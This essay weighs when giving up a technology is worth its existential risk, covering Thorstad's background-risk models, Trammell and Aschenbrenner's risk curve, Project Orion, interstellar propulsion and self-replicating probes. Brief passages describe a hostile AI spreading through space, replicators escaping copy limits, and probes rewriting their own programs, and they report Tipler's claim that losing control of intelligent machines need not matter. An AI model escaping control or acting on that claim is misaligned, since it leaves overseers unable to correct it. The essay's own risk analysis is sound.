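Even very high background risk leaves a high threshold for an irreplaceable technology, provided its benefits start soon. The threshold falls sharply if the benefits take tens of thousands of years to arrive. With a background risk of 20% a century, the chance of surviving 16,500 years is about one in 10^16, which is low enough to cancel the whole advantage of settled space over Earth on Bostrom's lowest figures.

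Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. *Three mistakes* reworks an estimate that a $250 billion biosecurity program would, in the most favorable case, cost about 13 cents per year of life saved. With a background risk of 20% a century, the most favorable figure is $50. Background risk therefore reduces both the potential benefit and the potential harm of a dangerous technology, because there is less future for it to improve or destroy.

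Uncertainty about the risk weakens Thorstad's conclusion. Greaves and colleagues think it would be hubristic to be more than 99.9% sure that humanity will not last a billion years. A 0.1% chance of lasting that long adds 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with four centuries on the pessimistic model. The 0.1% figure may be far too high, but any chance above about one in 2.5 million would still add more than four centuries.

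People who think that risk is high now usually reply that it will not stay high. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, among others, believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", which will end if people learn to handle their new powers. In Thorstad's model, two centuries at 20% risk per century followed by a permanent risk of 0.1% per century make the future worth about 640 centuries. If the danger lasts for fifty centuries, humanity has about one chance in 70,000 of surviving it, and the future is again worth about four centuries. The hypothesis therefore greatly raises the value of the future only if the period of danger is short and the world afterwards is very safe.

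Thorstad finds the reasons for expecting such a large drop thin. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad complains that they don't explain how that would make it thousands of times safer. If all countries acted as one, for example, they would care about everyone's survival and not just their own citizens'. For a country with 5% of the world's people, he reckons, this could make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important, and for a larger country the increase would be smaller. (He sets aside the possibility that artificial intelligence would end the danger.)

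The effect of a ban depends on what would end the time of perils. If only the banned technology could end it, the civilization would keep four of 640 centuries of value, for a p* of 99.4%. If the technology is one of the main dangers, giving it up might end the period. Then f could be above 1, in which case no risk would be worth taking.

### Stopping at a dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why risk might rise and then fall. In their model, more advanced technology is more dangerous, but people can reduce the danger by giving up some of the consumption it makes possible, for instance by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. While people are poor, they value extra goods highly and accept the danger. As they get richer, they value extra goods less and have more to lose, so they spend more of their wealth on safety. The result is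 an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the similar curve that some economists draw for income and pollution.

Civilization can survive indefinitely only if spending on safety can outpace the danger from new technology without reducing consumption, and if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough (γ > 1). A simulation of the risk curve sets current risk at about 0.1% a year, to match a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern. In the simulation, risk starts falling about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten dangerous years.

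Halting all progress at today's level would instead leave the risk at 0.1% a year, and civilization would last another 1,000 years on average. That is about 1.5 millionths of the expected duration from a 65% chance of lasting a billion years. Slowing progress without stopping it can also rule out long-term survival in this model. Survival is possible if technology grows exponentially, but if it grows only as a power of time, that power must be greater than five with the numbers used in the simulation.

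In the abstract of the paper's 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner state more generally that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically positive and may be high. They contrast this with earlier studies in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

Under any constant risk, catastrophe is eventually certain, but it may be very far off. With a risk of one in a billion a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting a billion years. How long a halted civilization would survive depends on how dangerous its technology is and on whether people could make it safer without inventing anything new, for instance by disarming. In the model without policy, they can't, because technology alone determines the risk.

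The model with policy assumes that a planner makes the best possible trade-off between consumption and safety. Thorstad criticized this assumption in an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, pointing out that safety is a global public good and that countries would rather leave the expense to others. He also objected that the earlier model made consumption the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The newer version makes technology the source of danger but still assumes good policy, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could overturn their result. Safety technology can also be dangerous. Thorstad's example is asteroid deflection, which some leading pessimists oppose developing because people could use it to steer asteroids towards Earth.

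### Surviving without flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a civilization could escape every catastrophe, settle the reachable universe, and still waste most of it. He treats the value of the future as the chance of surviving multiplied by how good the future is if people survive. If the chance of surviving is 80% and a surviving civilization would achieve 10% of what it could, then perfecting survival adds 2 percentage points of the attainable value, and perfecting the future adds 72. On those illustrative numbers, the failure to flourish is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

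MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, because a single moral mistake can lose most of the value. A rich and peaceful society could mistreat its digital minds, for example, or fill the galaxies with lives that are pleasant but much less valuable than others it could have supported. That could explain the low figure of 10%, even for a mature civilization with every technology it wants. Optimists reply that people with plenty of time and wealth would work out what is valuable, or that groups with different ideals would bargain so that each got most of what it wanted. Neither is guaranteed, especially if a few people or machines gain lasting control before these questions are settled.

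Quality affects p* only if it differs between the two futures. If civilization would achieve a tenth of its potential with or without the technology, the tenth cancels out. If going without would leave people with better institutions, and they would achieve a fifth instead, f doubles. Doubling an f of 10^-15 makes no practical difference, but doubling an f of 0.4 cuts p* from 60% to 20%. A difference in quality can therefore be decisive when good substitutes exist, but almost never is when the technology provides nearly all of the resources.

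It has a much greater effect on the case for waiting. On Ord's figures, a billion-year delay loses about 20% of the reachable galaxies. Ignoring background risk, that delay would still be worthwhile if it raised the quality of the future from 10% to more than 12.5%.

### If somebody else would use the stars

Other civilizations might use the starlight that humanity leaves unused. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues modeled civilizations that expand quickly and visibly change the regions they occupy. They argue that humanity has appeared surprisingly early in cosmic history, and that expanding civilizations would explain this because they fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. They estimate that each such civilization will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and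 that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

Ord estimates that the reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies. If Hanson and colleagues are right, humanity could get at most about 0.15% of them, so the loss from never leaving Earth is at least 650 times smaller than if humanity could get them all. This greatly reduces the number of lives lost but has a negligible effect on the threshold. Even if humanity's share is only 100,000 galaxies, f for an Earth-bound civilization is still just 2 × 10^-11, up from 10^-16.

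Someone who cares about good lives, whoever lives them, should also count what alien neighbors would do with humanity's share. Suppose they would realize a fraction a of the value that humanity left behind. Building the technology is then worth (1 − p)V + paV, because the neighbors would use humanity's share after an ordinary extinction. Giving it up is worth fV + a(1 − f)V, because they would use whatever the people on Earth do not. The neighbors therefore reduce the loss from both extinction and renunciation, but the two options are still equal when p = 1 − f.

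The threshold p* does fall if the catastrophe keeps the neighbors out. A hostile AI that killed everyone and then spread through space, creating nothing of value, would occupy galaxies that others could have used. Building is then worth only (1 − p)V, and p* becomes (1 − f)(1 − a). If f is close to zero and the neighbors would realize half the value, p* falls from almost 100% to about 50%. The value of a therefore matters for technologies whose failures could spread through space, but there is very little evidence for estimating it. Nobody has observed an alien civilization, the argument from humanity's earliness depends on disputed assumptions about how life evolves, and the value aliens would create in a galaxy depends on what they want.

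## Nuclear pulse propulsion, a technology already given up

People have already given up a fast and dangerous engine. From 1958 to 1965, American physicists and engineers worked on Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft propelled by a series of nuclear explosions. The United States stopped funding the project seventeen months after signing a treaty that banned the explosions it needed. Sixty years later, nobody has built such a spacecraft, and nothing else can yet do what Orion's designers expected of it.

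### How Orion would have worked

The ship throws a small nuclear bomb behind it. The bomb explodes at a distance, and part of the debris, now hot plasma, hits a thick metal plate at the ship's rear. Shock absorbers between this "pusher plate" and the rest of the ship turn each blow into a push the crew can withstand, then return the plate to its position for the next bomb.

The physicist Freeman Dyson, who worked on Orion for fifteen months, explained in *Death of a Project* (1965) that the ship could have both fast exhaust and high thrust. A rocket's starting weight roughly triples with each extra change of speed equal to its exhaust speed, so a rocket with slow exhaust would be far too heavy for long trips. Ordinary rockets have to contain their hot gas, which limits exhaust speed to about 4 kilometers per second with chemical fuel and 8 with a nuclear reactor. Electric engines have faster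 exhaust but very little thrust. Orion's explosions happen outside the ship, and the debris touches the plate for about a millisecond or less, too briefly to do more than superficial damage.

*Nuclear Pulse Propulsion* (Schmidt, Bonometti and Morton, 2000) describes an early plan for a 10,000-tonne ship with room for 150 people, which would have taken off from the ground, probably in Nevada, propelled by one nuclear explosion per second. A later design was small enough for Saturn V rockets to lift into orbit in pieces. It would have carried eight astronauts and about 100 tonnes of equipment and supplies to Mars and back in 125 days.

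Nobody ever propelled even a model with a nuclear explosion. The nearest thing was an experiment at Eniwetok in the Pacific, where physicists hung two graphite-coated steel spheres ten meters from a nuclear device and later recovered them kilometers away, missing only a few thousandths of an inch of graphite. The Orion team also used chemical explosives to fire jets of gas at samples of plate. Dyson recalls in *Experiments with Bomb-Propelled Spaceship Models* (1972) that these tests covered only part of the range of temperatures, pressures and durations that a real ship would meet, but that the results within that part agreed with the theory.

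The team also flew models powered by two-pound charges of high explosive. Several blew apart, but in November 1959 one flew on six charges, rose about 100 meters and came down intact by parachute. These tests make the basic idea credible, but they are much weaker evidence that a full-sized plate and its shock absorbers would have survived thousands of nuclear explosions in a row.

### Why the work stopped

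The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency was Orion's first sponsor but dropped the project in 1960. The Air Force took over, but by law it could fund only military projects, so its officials had to present a ship for exploring the planets as a weapon. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, saw no military need for it and refused to let the budget grow. In 1964 the Air Force said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and NASA declined that December. The whole project had cost $10 million by Dyson's account.

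By then the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water* (1963), usually called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, was in force. It prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion" in those places. This includes explosions used for propulsion, with no exception for small or peaceful ones. Engineers could still design an Orion ship and calculate its performance, but they could not test its engine in space or fly it.

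Dyson held four groups responsible for what he called Orion's murder: the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the treaty, and scientists in general, who took no interest in propulsion. He thought they all had good motives, but claimed that this was the first time in modern history that anyone had suppressed a major expansion of human technology for political reasons. He accepted that it might be wise to delay such advances until humanity was better organized to cope with them, but said those who had worked on Orion could not share this view.

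"Suppressed" seems too strong. Schmidt and colleagues also list reasons that had little to do with politics: full-scale tests would have been difficult and expensive, a rival nuclear engine was competing for support, and no planned mission needed so powerful a ship. Dyson wrote in his 1972 account that chemical rockets had already won the battle for government support when he left the project in September 1959, almost four years before the treaty. The treaty probably finished off a project that was already losing support, and Orion would still have needed someone with a reason to fund it had there been no treaty.

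Dyson's position was more complicated than the article suggests. In Retro Report's *Freeman Dyson*, he recalls testifying in the Senate for the treaty, which he says "meant death to Orion". When friends later asked whether he would restart the project if the money appeared, his answer was "an emphatic no", because the ship was by its nature "a filthy creature" (Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Flight Goes Mainstream*, 2012).

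### Dyson's starships

Orion was designed for travel between planets. In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), Dyson calculated what the same principle could achieve with hydrogen bombs. He estimated that their debris would move at 3,000 to 30,000 kilometers per second. A ship catches only part of the momentum, so the effective exhaust speed is between 750 and 15,000 kilometers per second. He then sketched a pessimistic design and an optimistic one.

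The pessimistic ship has to absorb the heat of each explosion without melting, which takes 5 million tons of copper spread a millimeter thick over a hemisphere 20 kilometers across. Thirty million bombs would accelerate the ship, with a payload the size of a small town, to 1,000 kilometers per second over a century. Even so, reaching the nearest star would take more than a thousand years. The fuel alone would have cost as much as the United States produced in a year.

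In the optimistic design, a thin coating on the plate boils away and carries off the heat, so the strength of the shock absorbers becomes the limit. Steel or nylon can store only so much energy per gram before it breaks, so each bomb can add at most about 30 meters per second to the ship's speed, however large the bomb is. Exploding one every three seconds gives the crew an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity. After ten days and 300,000 bombs, the ship reaches 10,000 kilometers per second, or about 3% of the speed of light. It would weigh 400,000 tons at departure, carry 10,000 tons of payload and cost about $100 billion in 1968 money.

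Dyson defines the ship's speed as the total of all changes of speed, including braking. A ship that had to stop would therefore cruise at about half that figure and take roughly 260 years to reach Alpha Centauri, not 130.

Dyson predicted that the first interstellar voyages were about 200 years away. If the economy kept growing at 4% a year, it would by then be a thousand times larger, and the optimistic ship would be as affordable as a Saturn V was in 1968. Even by his forecast, the end of Orion has not yet delayed any interstellar voyages.

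### What could replace it

The main alternatives are rockets that use controlled fusion and sails pushed by a beam of light. The best-known design of each kind is faster than Dyson's ships but carries far less.

| Design | Top speed (share of light speed) | Payload | What people have demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's pessimistic ship | 0.3% | A few million tons | Nothing at this scale |
| Dyson's optimistic ship | 3% | 10,000 tons | Plate samples and small models, with chemical explosives |
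| Daedalus (fusion rocket) | 12% | 450 tons | Single fusion pellets, far too weak |
| Starshot (laser-driven sail) | 20% | About a gram, sail included | Small laser arrays and sail samples |

Members of the British Interplanetary Society designed Daedalus in the 1970s as a robotic probe that would fly past Barnard's Star. It replaces bombs with small pellets of fusion fuel, and electron beams would ignite 250 of them each second. The fuel includes helium-3, which is so scarce on Earth that the designers proposed mining it from Jupiter's atmosphere.

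Laser fusion has so far yielded about a ten-thousandth of the energy per pellet that Daedalus needs, according to *The Physics of Interstellar Travel* (2026). In 2022, the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, first got more energy out of a pellet than the laser delivered to it. The facility could fire one or two pellets a day, while Daedalus would burn over 21 million a day.

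A more modest proposal, the Direct Fusion Drive, would use a small reactor to heat a propellant. *Feasibility study of a mission to Sedna* (2025) projects an exhaust speed of up to about 120 kilometers per second, much higher than any chemical rocket's, but a thrust of at most 55 newtons, about the weight of a 5.6-kilogram object on Earth. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) concludes that no conventional fusion scheme is fit for use in space today.

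Sails carry no fuel. The Starshot plan, which the billionaire Yuri Milner announced in 2016, would use about 100 million small lasers on the ground to focus 100 gigawatts on a sail about five meters wide for ten minutes. *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Benford, 2026) argues that the project found conceptual answers to most of its main problems, but estimates that the laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond the state of the art. The project has been on hold since 2024. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that researchers have combined tens of lasers in the laboratory and assembled sail material at the scale of millimeters.

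Some of the physics is better established. Sails driven by sunlight have flown, including Japan's IKAROS, and Benford describes experiments in which small conical sails rode stably on a microwave beam. In *High-Power Laser Drives Motion in Ultra-thin Photonic Crystal Lightsails* (2026), researchers suspended a thin perforated membrane on a flexible mount and measured how far a laser's light pushed it. But moving a mounted membrane slightly is still very far from propelling a free sail, on which a 100-gigawatt beam would exert about 670 newtons.

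Orion has an advantage over a sail because it can deliver a heavy payload and stop. Starshot's probe would cross the Alpha Centauri system at a fifth of light speed and send back perhaps 100 kilobytes of data. To slow down, a sail needs a second laser near its destination, or a mirror there to reflect the first beam back. How much Orion's advantage matters depends on how small a payload could start a settlement and whether people could launch such payloads between galaxies by other means.

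### What giving up Orion costs

At cosmic scale, the loss depends on whether any equally good method ever works. Since reach grows with the cube of speed, as Ord found, a ship as fast as Daedalus could get to about 47 times as much matter as Dyson's optimistic ship. (The ratio is the same if both spend half their speed on braking.) Let q be the chance that someone eventually builds a ship that fast, with enough payload to found a settlement. Suppose that without either kind of ship nobody leaves the Solar System, and that what remains is worth practically nothing by comparison. Then, taking what Orion could reach as one unit:

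- With Orion available, the future is worth 47q + (1 − q).
- Without Orion, it is worth 47q.

Dividing the second figure by the first gives f, and p* follows from it. If only the Milky Way matters, f equals q, because the extra speed hardly helps when even Dyson's ship could cross the galaxy in a few million years.

| Chance that a faster method works (q) | p* if reach grows with speed | p* if only the Milky Way matters |
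|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 16% | 90% |

The values in the middle column are low because Orion is irreplaceable only if every faster engine fails, and in that case there is much less to lose. The last column shows that this result depends on other galaxies being worth reaching.

A high value of q seems reasonable. Fusion rockets would use the same kind of reaction as hydrogen bombs, light sails would use light pressure, which has been measured, and engineers could spend a thousand years making one of them work without losing much of the reachable universe. The model also makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody could leave without a fast ship. Today's rockets would need tens or hundreds of thousands of years to reach the nearest star, which is short compared with the age of the galaxy, though nobody knows how to keep a ship or its passengers going for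 that long.

The nearer-term loss could be much larger. Bonometti, Morton and Schmidt, in *External Pulsed Plasma Propulsion And its Potential for the Near Future*, estimate that a modern version could carry people to Mars in one to three months instead of six to twelve. It could also reach a threatening asteroid quickly and push it off course with the same explosions that propel the ship. Dyson hoped that colonies around other stars would ensure that humanity survived any catastrophe in the Solar System.

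If earlier settlements would have cut the yearly risk of extinction by even 0.01 percentage points, each century without them would reduce the future's expected value by about 1%. That is about 500,000 times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. But an eight-person trip to Mars is not a refuge, and Orion could have raised the risk instead. The Air Force wanted a weapons platform in orbit, and one of Dyson's optimistic ship designs needed 300,000 hydrogen bombs, more than all the nuclear weapons that have ever existed at one time. Manufacturing bombs on that scale in the 1960s might well have made humanity less likely to reach the stars.

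Orion gives only limited support to the general claim that little is lost by giving up a method if another can do its job later. The argument rests on physics rather than a record of successful replacement, since after six decades no other engine can carry heavy loads quickly around the Solar System, let alone to another star. Propulsion is also an unusually favorable case for the claim, because many methods can push a ship and the result is the same whichever one works.

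It is also unclear whether anyone has given up Orion for good. The treaty has no end date, but a country can leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests. The parties can also amend it by a majority that includes the United States, Britain and Russia. France and China never signed, although Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* says that they abide by its terms. Bonometti and colleagues, who were NASA engineers when they argued for reviving Orion, thought the remaining obstacles were political, not technical. An approaching asteroid could quickly remove those obstacles, but engineers would then have to rush the tests that the Orion team never got to make.

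## Self-replicating interstellar probes

A payload could be very small if it could build everything else after it arrived. A probe that copied itself from local raw materials would do this, and Earth would not need to send a ship to every star. Writers often call such a machine a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied self-copying machines in theory but never applied the idea to spacecraft. The reason to give up such probes is that a machine that can multiply across a galaxy might be impossible to stop.

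### How copying fills a galaxy

The physicist Frank Tipler described the best-known plan in *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), the Catalan translation of a paper he published in English in 1980. A probe brakes at a nearby star and looks for asteroids and comets to mine for metals and carbon compounds. It uses these to build copies of itself and its rocket engines, then sends the copies on to the next stars, where they do the same. It could also build a space habitat and grow people there from genetic information stored in its computer.

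If each probe makes one working copy per cycle and keeps working, the number of probes doubles every cycle. One probe becomes 1,024 after ten cycles, about a million after twenty, and about 275 billion after 38, which is more than one for every star in the Milky Way. Tipler considers probes that travel at 5% of the speed of light between stars five light years apart and need a century to build their copies. Each cycle then takes 200 years, and 38 cycles take 7,600 years.

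The probes could not reach all the galaxy's stars in 7,600 years, because the leading ones would have covered only 190 light years of a galaxy about 100,000 light years across. The number of probes grows exponentially only while there are plenty of unvisited stars nearby. After that, growth depends on how fast the frontier moves. At five light years every 200 years, crossing the galaxy takes 4 million years, which is Tipler's estimate. With the rockets of 1980, he gets 300 million years, still short compared with the age of the galaxy.

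Replication also makes the loss of Orion look smaller. Tipler suggested sending the first probe on a chemical rocket at about 90 kilometers per second and having it build much faster ships at the next star. The first probe would take more than 10,000 years to arrive, but he thought three probes would cost only about $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program. The first probe's speed hardly matters if its payload still works on arrival and can build the faster ships.

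### The universe in six hours

Tipler's probes move from star to star. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) instead proposes launching probes directly at every reachable galaxy, perhaps with a few staging points outside the Milky Way. On arrival, each replicator would build launchers and send probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

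Armstrong and Sandberg assume that future engineers can eventually do anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task that anyone can perform. Most of the plan depends on the assumption about automation.

The energy would come from the Sun. Machines would take Mercury apart and turn half of it into solar collectors, mainly large mirrors that focus sunlight on generators. This is called a Dyson swarm, after Freeman Dyson. The work would begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that it takes five years to turn the material into working collectors.

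On these figures, the first square kilometer of collectors supplies about 3 gigawatts, enough to lift material for nearly 700 more square kilometers in five years. Those collectors power more mining, and the cycle repeats until Mercury is gone after 31 years. Most of the mining happens in the last four years, when the machines would have to remove more than a trillion tonnes a second. The calculation shows there is enough energy for this, but it assumes that mining and refining equipment can multiply as fast as the power supply.

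That is the plan's boldest use of automation, but the conclusion would hold even if it were far too optimistic. Going from 3 gigawatts to the full swarm takes about 55 doublings. If each doubling took a century, the swarm would be ready in about 5,500 years, and on Ord's figures the delay would put about a millionth of the currently reachable galaxies out of reach.

Electromagnetic guns or lasers would then launch the probes, with an assumed efficiency of 50%. The launcher stays behind, so each probe needs fuel only to stop. Its payload is a replicator weighing 30 grams, including a computer running an artificial intelligence and arms for handling materials. Armstrong and Sandberg chose this figure partly by analogy with acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into oak trees. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design Robert Freitas described in *A Self-Reproducing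 Interstellar Probe* (1980). That design would need 500 years to copy itself. The two figures differ by a factor of 17 million, and acorns are a poor guide to which is more realistic, because an acorn grows in soil with air and water and does not have to make a computer or a rocket engine.

A fission rocket would have to weigh about 35 tonnes to stop a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, the rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter, so Armstrong and Sandberg use fusion and antimatter for the faster probes. The last two columns of the table show how long the whole Dyson swarm would have to run to launch all the probes.

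| Rocket for stopping | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies in reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

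The masses are for probes with 30-gram replicators. The six hours in the paper's title is how long the slowest of these launches takes with the light replicator. Even the slowest launch with the heavy replicator takes a negligible part of the Sun's lifetime.

Most of the probes in the last row are spares in case dust destroys the others. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the distance, the density of the dust and the probe's cross-section, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume is one square centimeter. They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. If there were ten times as much dust, their formula would require hundreds of trillions of the fastest probes for each of the most distant galaxies.

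The cross-section looks like a bigger problem for the slower designs. A 35-tonne probe with a cross-section of one square centimeter would be about 18 kilometers long, even if it were solid uranium. At a more practical one square meter, it would hit about 500 dangerous grains on the longest journeys, if the dust follows the distribution in the paper. A heavy probe could carry a shield or survive larger impacts, but the launch times in the table do not allow for shielding.

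### Whether anyone can build one

Nobody has yet built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that this will soon change. He reports 3D-printed electric motors that machines could make from materials found in every star system, and a way to print circuits for neural networks from similar materials. *To evolve or not to evolve*, another study of replicating machines, proposes using vacuum tubes instead of microchips because they need only a few materials, all easy to extract on the Moon. It concedes that the tubes are bulky and that complex computers would be difficult to build from them. Tipler's probe needs a computer about as intelligent as a person, so Ellery's claim that such probes are imminent seems premature.

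Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether anyone has worked out every step for turning asteroid iron into machine parts without supplies from Earth. It also questions whether a probe could make electrical insulation and chip packaging without organic materials, and whether any material would survive more than 10,000 years of travel. These are a practitioner's suspicions rather than research results. Living cells show that complete self-copying is physically possible, at least on a planet with water, but a self-replicating probe would also have to manufacture a spacecraft.

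The difficulty is closure, the fraction of its own parts, materials and know-how that a production system can make for itself. Suppose a 500-tonne replicator can make 99% of its mass and carries 50 tonnes of the parts it cannot make. Each copy needs 5 tonnes of those parts, so the replicator can have only ten descendants in total, however much iron and sunlight are available. Engineers could therefore prevent runaway growth by designing machines that cannot make some essential part, but those machines could not spread across a galaxy unless someone kept supplying it.

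### Why nobody has seen one

Tipler described these probes to argue that humanity is alone. If another technological species had arisen in the Milky Way a few hundred million years ago, its probes would have had time to get here. Nobody has found any, so he concluded that no such species exists. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016) credits Michael Hart with publishing the same kind of argument in 1975, about travelers who colonize other stars in person. Tipler's version was harder to answer, because long journeys are less of a problem for machines than for living travelers.

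Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that any species able to build such probes would realize that building them was suicidal. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) summarizes their argument that the probes would behave too much like viruses and would endanger both their makers and anyone they met. Sagan and Newman also assumed much faster copying than Tipler did. According to *Cosmological thinking* (2010), they calculated that the descendants of a single probe could convert the galaxy's entire mass into copies within 2 million years.

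Copies of a 30-gram replicator would need only about 144 doublings to weigh as much as all the stars in the Milky Way, if the average star weighed as much as the Sun. This calculation is better read as a warning about exponential growth than as a forecast, because the copies would still have to travel between stars, and stars are mostly hydrogen and helium, which are not much use for building machines.

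The reply is a weak explanation of why no probes are here, because it has to hold for every civilization and every group within one. Armstrong and Sandberg note that some groups might launch probes to escape their rulers, and that the rulers might launch probes of their own to stop them. The reply is much stronger as advice to a single civilization, since a machine can be too dangerous to build whether or not others refrain. But a permanent ban would have to bind every later group on Earth, and Armstrong and Sandberg expect launching probes to become easier for small groups as the total energy supply grows.

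*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) extends the argument to other galaxies. Its model has three inputs: how often a self-spreading technology starts in a galaxy, how fast it travels, and how early in cosmic history the first one could start. Let X be the average number of waves of expansion that would have reached a galaxy by now, including any that began there. If the waves start independently, the chance that a galaxy is still untouched is e^−X. Half of all galaxies have been reached when X is about 0.69, and 99.9% when X is about 6.9, so ten times as many launches would raise the share of galaxies reached from half to nearly all.

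Self-replicating probes could fill half the universe from relatively few launches. If they travel at a tenth of the speed of light and the first could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, one launch per million galaxies is enough. Near light speed, one per billion would do.

Kipping cautions that if a transformed galaxy no longer produces observers like us, we could only ever find ourselves in an untouched one, even if nearly all the others were full. Finding our galaxy untouched would therefore not show that almost nobody has ever launched a self-replicating probe. He also considers the self-indication assumption, which favors hypotheses on which more observers exist. More launches would go with more civilizations but leave less room for them, so the number of observers is proportional to X times e^−X. The assumption therefore most favors X = 1, where this number is greatest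 and about 63% of galaxies have been reached. Philosophers have not agreed on which rule of reasoning is right. In any case, an empty sky is weak evidence about how often replicators escape control, because the sky would also look empty if nobody had ever built one.

### Runaway copying and loss of control

The danger nearest to Earth arises before any probe leaves. If replicators do the mining in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, they must multiply on Mercury and then stop. After 83 doublings, the copies of one 30-gram replicator would weigh about as much as the planet. There would be little warning, because ten doublings earlier they would weigh only a thousandth as much.

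A limit on copying would help. A biologist commenting on *Science Fiction and the Probe* pointed out that human embryonic cells have one, typically about 40 doublings. With the same limit, a 30-gram replicator could produce about a trillion machines weighing 33 million tonnes in total, which is no threat to a planet. But a trillion machines is four for every star in the Milky Way, so a limit that protects Mercury would not necessarily stop replicators from spreading through the galaxy.

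Copying errors might remove the limit. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes how errors accumulating over very long periods could turn harmless explorers into "berserkers" that destroy worlds. If one copy in a billion lost its restraints, about 250 of 250 billion probes would be unrestrained, and any that copied themselves faster than the other probes would eventually outnumber them.

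A machine can guard well against random errors by calculating a checksum, a short number derived from its whole program, and running only if the number is correct. A 64-bit checksum misses a random error about once in 18 billion billion cases. Even if all 250 billion copies were damaged, the chance of missing even one would be about one in 70 million. Tipler similarly proposed building the controls so deeply into the program that a machine without them could not reproduce. Sending probes directly to distant targets also helps, because crossing the galaxy in five-light-year steps takes about 20,000 generations, and each is another chance for an error.

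But a checksum would not catch a mistake in the original design, which every copy would repeat. It also would not stop a machine that could rewrite its own program and had a reason to. Tipler's probes would be as intelligent as people and would face unforeseen problems many light years from anyone who could correct them.

His other two answers are less convincing. One is that settlers at each star could destroy any stray machines, which assumes that the settlers would be stronger. Kipping cites simulations by Duncan Forgan in which probes that prey on other probes generally do not reduce their prey's numbers much. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest sending "police probes" everywhere first, which might work better but would require trusting the police probes instead. Tipler's other answer is that losing control need not matter, because intelligent machines would be humanity's heirs and have the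 same right to freedom. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he adds that people have just as much reason to fear losing control of their biological descendants. His argument might hold for machines that lead good lives, in which case losing control of them would forfeit less than extinction would. It does not apply to mindless machines that turn asteroids into more machines.

Mindless replicators could also take galaxies that other civilizations would have used well. That would lower the break-even probability p*, as it does for a hostile AI that spreads through space. If Tipler is right that there are no other civilizations, p* depends only on how much of the universe people could settle without self-replicating machines.

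## Settling the cosmos without self-replicating machines

People could give up self-replicating probes in several ways, and some would cost far more than others. From the mildest to the strictest, they could adopt:

- a supervision rule, under which machines may copy themselves only where people are present and in control
- a copying ban, which forbids any system of machines that could copy itself even under supervision, so that people must do some of the essential work
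- a home-industry rule, which forbids industry to grow anywhere outside the Solar System, so that nobody at another star may build new factories or ships.

Only the home-industry rule would stop settlements from multiplying. A town that builds ships and founds more towns is reproducing much as Tipler's probe does, except that people do the work. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), which included a design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, pointed out that Earth's economy already makes all its own machines as long as people run it.

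The copying ban has to cover systems as well as single machines. In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) plan a robotic lunar industry but refuse to call it a self-replicator, because no site would hold a complete set of equipment. For example, one laboratory might make the computer chips for every robot on the Moon. No machine in such a network copies itself, but the whole network can repeatedly double in size without human help.

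### Visiting every star

Exploration does not require any kind of replication, although the first simulations made exploring without it look hopeless. *Exploring the Galaxy using space probes* (Bjørk, 2007) models large host probes that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Each host flies to a region of 40,000 stars and releases smaller probes. These fly past the stars one by one, always heading for the nearest unvisited one, and then return to the host, which carries them to the next region. Exploring one region takes roughly 100,000 years.

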